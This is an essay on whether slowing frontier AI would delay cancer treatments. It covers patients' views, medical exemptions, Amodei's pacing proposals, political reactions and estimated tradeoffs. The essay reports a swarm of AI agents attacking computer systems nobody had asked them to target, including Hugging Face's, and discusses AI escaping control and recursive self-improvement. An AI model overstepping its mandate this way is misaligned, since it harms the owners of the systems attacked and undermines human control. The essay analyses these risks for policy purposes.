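*Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) reports a survey of 2,039 US adults. About two-thirds had little trust that their health system would use AI responsibly, and 58% had little trust that it would make sure an AI tool did not harm them. These people might still welcome a new drug found with AI.

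None of these studies asked patients whether they would accept a risk to other people in return for a cure. Their willingness to endure harsh chemotherapy for a 1% chance of survival doesn't show whether they would. *Saying the quiet part out loud*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is closer to the question. It discusses accepting a risk to everyone for personal gain and suggests that disagreements about pausing AI may partly come down to this trade-off. Its author suspects that people who hold this view suffer consequences for admitting it, and links to an anonymous poll. But a poll of forum readers who chose to answer can't show what patients think. Researchers could ask patients, for example, whether they would want a treatment a year sooner if that added one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that could kill their families.

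### Patients and relatives who disagree

Jake Seliger, an American writer, lost his tongue to cancer surgery in 2023, and the cancer soon came back. He died in August 2024, aged 40. In his 2023 essay *I'm dying of squamous cell carcinoma, and the treatments that might save me are just out of reach*, he blamed the FDA for keeping promising drugs from people like him, and he thought dying patients should be free to take much greater risks. He was asking for drugs that already existed, and he would have borne most of the danger himself. His essay is a strong plea for easier access to experimental drugs, but it doesn't show that he would have wanted to speed up AI at everyone's risk.

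Hope for much longer lives can make a death now even harder to accept. *Too Soon*, another LessWrong post, mourns a woman whose doctors had dismissed her concerns for years. Its author expects medicine to start extending healthy life faster than people age within two decades. For anyone who believes that, someone who dies today may have missed a very long life by only a few years, and each year of delay adds tens of millions of such deaths.

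Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also has personal reasons to want speed, but she argues for slowing down. She carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and her mother, who has the same mutation, got breast cancer at 45. Pierson published *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* in The Atlantic in June 2026, when she was 35. Surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier, so she could no longer conceive naturally. Amodei mentored her when she was a student hoping to use AI to detect cancer. She now hopes for delays, and she wanted GPT-6, OpenAI's next major model, to be a disappointment.

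One of Pierson's reasons is that AI is unlikely to cure cancer soon. She gives much the same explanation as Javorsky and adds that researchers can't experiment freely on cancer patients. She also thinks scientists have yet to make full use of the AI they have. Her doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data and now describe what they want in plain English. She would welcome more powerful AI if cures were its only result, but she thinks its other effects are arriving faster than anyone can make sure they are good. Her example is the release of Fable 5. Anthropic filtered out biology, and it also shut the model down entirely after a US government order barred foreigners from using it.

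Pierson's willingness to wait carries moral weight because she could die as a result. But a slowdown would also affect people who have not agreed to take that risk, so delay raises the same consent problem as speed. Someone whose breast cancer has already spread may have no time to wait, while Pierson can still reduce her risk through surgery and screening.

Her forecast also makes the choice easier than it seems from the essay's title. If faster AI probably won't produce a cure in time for her, she gives up little by slowing it down. The choice would be much harder for someone in her position who believed Amodei's forecast that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95%. That person would have to weigh a good chance of survival against a danger to everyone else, and we can't infer from Pierson's essay what they would choose.

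Like Seliger, Tristan Harris had close experience of cancer, but it led him to quite different demands. Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, lost his mother to the disease in 2018. On the center's podcast, he said the promise of a cure is powerful because nearly everyone knows someone who has died of cancer, and that people should examine that promise closely for the same reason.

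Other patient advocates care less about the speed of AI than about who controls it. In *Come With Me If You Want To Live* (2026), Matthew Zachary, who survived brain cancer as a young man, calls the use of AI to find drugs and help oncologists "extraordinary". He is much more doubtful about the chatbots and digital assistants that companies are building for cancer patients. He writes that "desperation can drive adoption without creating trust". A patient might ask ChatGPT to explain a pathology report at two in the morning, but refuse to let software recommend another round of chemotherapy.

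Sick people's use of AI may not amount to consent. Millions may use it because they can't reach a doctor, and a company could mistake this for support for its plans. Zachary wants developers to ask patients what they need and to say who is accountable when a product fails. He describes a woman with advanced breast cancer trying to find out why her insurer refused a scan that her oncologist had ordered three weeks earlier.

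## Can medical AI go ahead while the most capable AI is slowed?

Patients would have less to fear from a slowdown if it left medical AI alone. Newton, who opposes slowing AI, wants any law to exempt medicine. Javorsky, who campaigns for limits on superintelligence, thinks most of AI's benefits in medicine so far have come from specialised systems. Both could probably accept a policy that speeds up specialised medical AI and slows general-purpose frontier AI.

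Letting medical AI go ahead while slowing the most capable AI works well when the medical AI is a tool that does one job. It is much harder when the medical AI is a general model that runs laboratory research, because the skills that make it useful to biologists are the same ones that worry people who fear losing control of AI.

### The case for treating them separately

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best evidence that medicine can advance without general AI. It can't write software or plan an experiment. AI programs had finished designing the drug rentosertib before ChatGPT came out, so it would be in the same trial today if frontier AI had not advanced since 2021.

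Good data and trial places are also in short supply, as Javorsky argues, and a slowdown in frontier AI would not make either scarcer.

Lawmakers could exempt most medical AI tools from rules on the most capable AI without mentioning medicine. In June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory tests only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. His later proposals apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A program that reads mammograms needs a tiny fraction of the computing power of a frontier model, and most firms that sell such programs are not frontier companies. These proposals are not the catch-all rules that Newton reasonably fears.

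### The case against

General models have begun to do work that used to need specialised ones. Anthropic's Mythos models, for example, predicted the effects of changes to a gene-therapy virus better than AI built for proteins. If this continues, the best medical AI may be a frontier model used by a biologist.

The two kinds of AI also share methods, staff and chips. AlphaFold relies on a technique called attention, which language models also use, so slower research on general AI could leave medical developers with fewer ideas to borrow. But a slowdown might also make chips cheaper for drug developers. Lifland and his colleagues favour a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, and companies might rent out the chips they could not use for that research.

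A legal definition of "medical" would be hard to write. If a law exempted any model "developed for medical use", a company could train a general model, call it a cancer researcher and avoid the slowdown. A model that can read every cancer paper, write software to analyse the results and plan a year of experiments could also help build more capable AI. A narrow definition, such as one covering only devices the FDA has authorised, would close that loophole but leave out nearly all drug discovery.

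### Three test cases

If software that reads mammograms, like that in the Swedish screening trial, goes wrong, women miss a diagnosis or go back for needless tests, and a screening programme can count both. The software doesn't help anyone build a weapon or a better AI. If all frontier development stopped tomorrow, the English screening trial could continue unchanged unless a badly drafted law restricted it too.

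**A protein-design model** proposes molecules and does not act on its own, so slowing it would do little to keep AI under human control. But someone might use it to design a toxin or alter a virus, so it needs safeguards against misuse, and a medical exemption should not remove them. Slower progress in general-purpose models would probably slow protein designers only a little at first, since Mythos 5.2 was only slightly better at this work than the weaker Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's own test.

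**A general model running laboratory research.** Suppose a university connects a frontier model to its laboratory robots and asks it to find out what starts the scarring in pulmonary fibrosis. The model chooses experiments, writes code to analyse them and works for weeks with little supervision. A stronger model helps more with this kind of work, and the gap between Mythos and Opus was much wider on a broader test of scientific research. But a model would also need to plan, program and work alone to build its successor or escape control, so a law that allowed such models only for research on a named disease would still allow those abilities.

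Lawmakers could instead restrict how people use the model. Under a rule Amodei proposed in November 2026, a company would have to wait some weeks before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. It could use the model for research on scarring from the first day. This is a more promising way to protect medicine than an exemption, because it limits the use that speeds up AI without restricting biology research.

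Whether such limits would hold back medical AI could depend on their wording. The law Amodei proposes would stop companies from using a new model to improve future *frontier* models, so they could still use it to build a better protein-design model. Anthropic's voluntary version covers research to improve "future AI models", which might rule that out.

### Strict rules for AI, quicker ones for medicines

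In his June essay, Amodei distinguishes AI itself from the things people make with it. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which governments test before allowing them to fly. He would let the government block a model, but only for one of the four dangers he lists, such as biological weapons or loss of control. With new medicines, he worries more that regulators will be too slow.

This is different from exempting medical AI, because a frontier model used only for cancer research would still have to pass the tests. Only the drugs it discovered could reach patients by a quicker route. The model might even be less likely than most to pass, since a model that is very good at biology is more likely to fail a test for help with biological weapons.

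There is a good reason to treat medical AI and the most capable AI differently. A bad drug harms the people who take it, and a regulator can withdraw it. An AI that has escaped control could harm people who never used it, and it might be impossible to withdraw.

Amodei adds that faster medical approval could make AI less dangerous by helping countries defend themselves against biological attacks. If someone released an engineered virus, a vaccine that reached people in two months could save many more lives than one that took nine. So at least some medical reforms would both help patients and reduce the danger from AI.

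### What Amodei asked for in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable 50 years ago. He still concludes that AI companies must slow down.

Amodei's first reason is that AI has begun to speed up the development of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he fears could outpace people's ability to control the results. His second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

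Amodei wants developers to have "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability. They would use the time for alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Training would continue during the slowdown, and progress would "still seem fast". He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them.

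If Amodei's medical forecast is right, a great many people could die because of the delay. But even if AI would have saved all 62 million people who die each year, a year's delay would be worth it for people now alive if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. Amodei's lowest estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If all of that were a risk of extinction, cutting it by a tenth would be enough. So his position is consistent, provided safety researchers can make that much progress in a year.

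Competition limits how long companies can slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China. That lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a delay of one to two years would probably need China's agreement. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks countries could most easily agree to ban plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A shared speed limit on self-improving AI would be much harder to negotiate.

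### What he added in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also starts with medicine. Amodei trained as a biologist and went into AI because he thought it would eventually be the best way to find treatments. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

He also objects to asking whether AI's benefits are worth its risks, as if the risk were fixed, because developers can reduce it. Bostrom's timing model allows for this too. But patients would still die while developers worked to reduce the risk, so somebody has to decide how long to wait.

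The essay sets out five principles for a law:

- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model, including before they used it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with roughly the access of employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days at first before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait.
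- Companies could not train or release models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI*, lists some steps Anthropic has taken on its own. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, though safety researchers can use the model at once. It has delayed the main training of its next model from November to at least January. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

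Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This step could affect medical researchers sooner than the others, because laboratories without special access will have to keep using older models.

Critics who fear extinction think the steps are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models would produce AI that nobody could stop. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity 84 more days. He thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, whatever its rivals do. Amodei wants a law applying the longer wait to every frontier company.

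Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the proposals but is frustrated that Amodei keeps opening with AI's great potential, which he asserts more than he argues for. The complaint is fair for medicine. A belief in future cures is a reason not to stop AI forever, but choosing between a 14-day wait and a 90-day one would require an estimate of how many patients each extra month would harm.

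### Who agreed, who objected, and whether they mentioned patients

Within nine hours of the September essay, the heads of three rival AI efforts had endorsed it, Berkowitz reports, but none of them mentioned patients or cures in their quoted replies. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds AI models, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that companies needed to pace the development of frontier AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, so he knows better than most what AI can do for biology.

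Altman wrote that safety checks "have significant costs" but that pacing "will be well worth this cost", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). He was weighing this cost against recklessness under pressure from competitors, and did not say how much of it would fall on people waiting for treatment.

In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had already made a similar request in a letter asking the US government to build the means to control the pace of AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

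Others in the industry objected. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, a chipmaker, thinks people exaggerate the risks. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, warned that China would catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they refused, their plan was just an attempt to get rules that would protect them from competitors.

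Trump rejected the idea too. He told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that critics were raising "things that won't happen". The next day he posted that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, attributes Trump's enthusiasm for AI to the race with China, the building of data centres, a booming stock market and his place in history. Basu does not list cures among these reasons, and Trump does not mention them in his quoted remarks.

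So the public debate was mostly about China, business and catastrophe. Amodei, who wanted to slow down, said more about patients than his most powerful opponents did. That makes a political bargain harder, since a medical exemption might satisfy Newton but would not satisfy someone who opposes a slowdown because China might win.

On 29 September, about two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Six companies have since agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters (December 2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.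 These voluntary commitments concern how companies manage safety, and hiring an auditor need not delay medical research.

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Taken literally, that position also means giving up any cure that only an uncontrollable superintelligence could find.

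One proposal is to measure ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A limit based on perplexity would treat a general model the same way whether people used it to study cancer or write advertisements. It would not naturally apply to a protein-design model trained on biological sequences, so no medical exemption would be needed to spare much specialised AI. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

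### Companies that sell both cures and safety

In October 2024 Amodei wrote that he and Anthropic said little about AI's benefits because companies that promote them can sound like propagandists, and because it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting your own business. Two years later, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, he told investors that cancer and heart disease would be relics within a decade.

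He linked that promise to safety. In *Disease relics*, Reece (2026) quotes him as saying that the company that "gets the risks right" will have society's "license to operate" and can then deliver the benefits. Reece, a software developer, thought this was the best justification he had seen for Anthropic's approach, but suspected that too much talk of doom would make people distrust every AI company.

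The argument suits Anthropic well, because the hope of cures is a reason to build powerful AI and the danger is a reason to let a careful company build it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slower race. The company was also telling investors that its products could eventually serve a market worth $30 trillion. Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself.

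Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the same interest, and asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Amodei notes that six weeks is a long delay when American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after he announced the steps, so investors did not seem to expect the steps to do the company much harm.

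None of this shows that Amodei is insincere, and his family history suggests he isn't. But the forecast of cures and the promise of safety both help promote his company, so outsiders should check each separately. Clinical trials can test the forecast, and the embedded evaluators can report on safety if they are free to publish their findings.

### How much would each policy delay treatment?

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so supporters can claim benefits that would never appear and opponents can attack plans that nobody has made. Lifland and his colleagues have, however, used a model of AI progress to estimate how long each measure would delay AI that could do nearly all office work.

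The table applies their estimates to the earlier cancer example, in which AI leads to treatments that prevent a tenth of cancer deaths and any delay to AI delays those treatments by half as long. The last column assumes, as an extreme case, that AI would have saved everyone who dies during the delay. It shows how much the measure would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save as many people now alive as would die because of the delay. The bottom row uses the extra time Amodei hopes for, not a result from the model.

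| Measure | Delay to more capable AI | Extra deaths in the cancer example | Cut in extinction risk needed in the extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days | About 3,000 to 4,000 | Less than 0.01 percentage points |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 4 weeks | About 38,000 | 0.06 points |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | About 150,000 to 210,000 | 0.2 to 0.3 points |
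| Slowdown of one to two years | 1 to 2 years | 500,000 to 1 million | 0.8 to 1.5 points |

The six-week training delay has so little effect in the model because other research continues meanwhile, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The two waiting periods add up because, in the model, companies apply them repeatedly as AI improves. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain. They also measure only the delay to AI, and nobody has measured how much later treatments would reach patients as a result.

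The safety benefit is just as uncertain. Lifland thinks the 60- to 90-day wait is helpful but too short. Nobody knows how much safer an extra month of alignment research would make AI, so we can't tell whether any row of the table is a good trade-off.

| Policy | Likely medical cost | Likely safety gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause on frontier AI | Grows with every year it lasts, mostly for treatments that need much more capable AI | Possibly the largest, if other countries join and researchers use the time well |
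| Speed limit on using AI to build AI | Weeks or months, and researchers keep the models they have | Modest unless the waits are long |
| Tests before release | Low if a model passes, high for biologists if it fails | Good against misuse, weaker against accidents before release |
| Medical exemption | Lowers the cost of the other policies | None, and a loss if general models slip through |
| More money for trials and biological data | None, and treatments should arrive sooner | Little directly |

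Lifland's group would use a full pause to try to negotiate an international slowdown. US Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. In the cancer example, a five-year pause would lead to about 2.5 million extra deaths. A pause could still be the right choice if the risk from AI is high and the extra time makes AI safer. Leicht worries that AI progress would resume later in worse conditions, in which case patients would have waited without any gain in safety.

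**A speed limit.** A waiting period does the least damage to medicine for each month it slows AI, because laboratories can keep using existing models and even new ones. A company could cheat by passing off AI research as something else, so the rule needs inspectors inside the company. The rule also does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists.

**Tests before release** need not take long, and a government could let approved laboratories use a model that was too dangerous for the public. But a test before release comes too late if the model causes harm while the company is still training it or using it internally, so Amodei's November proposals also cover those stages. Companies have not published how long the full set of tests would take, or how many medical researchers would have to wait for the results.

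A medical exemption should cover mammography readers and similar tools, which pose none of the dangers that the slowdown is meant to prevent. A limit on computing power would exempt most of them anyway. For general models, an exemption would be either too narrow to help much or so broad that it defeated the purpose of the slowdown.

Spending on trials and data could make up for some of the delay. In the cancer example, a 60- to 90-day wait would delay treatments by about two months. The idle time between drug trials recently grew by three months, so reversing that increase would more than offset the delay for future patients. A one-year slowdown would delay treatments by six months in this example, and better-run trials might recover that time too.

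Supporters of speed can fairly reply that governments should make drug trials faster whether or not they slow AI. Patients might get treatments sooner still if governments did this without slowing AI. But faster trials would help even if the hopes for AI turned out to be wrong, and they would help people who are ill now.

More funding would also be cheap by the standards of the AI industry. One per cent of what investors expected to spend on superintelligence in 2026 would equal about three-quarters of the US National Cancer Institute's budget. No reliable estimate exists of how many extra treatments that money would produce. Much would depend on whether it paid for trial staff and shared data or for more drug candidates to join those already waiting for trials.

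The biggest unknown in these estimates is how much sooner laboratories would find a drug with a newer model. AI companies could measure this by randomly giving some laboratories the newest model and others the previous one. If the newest model saved only two weeks, a slowdown would do little harm to these laboratories' future patients, but if it saved a year, people who want to slow AI would need a much stronger case.
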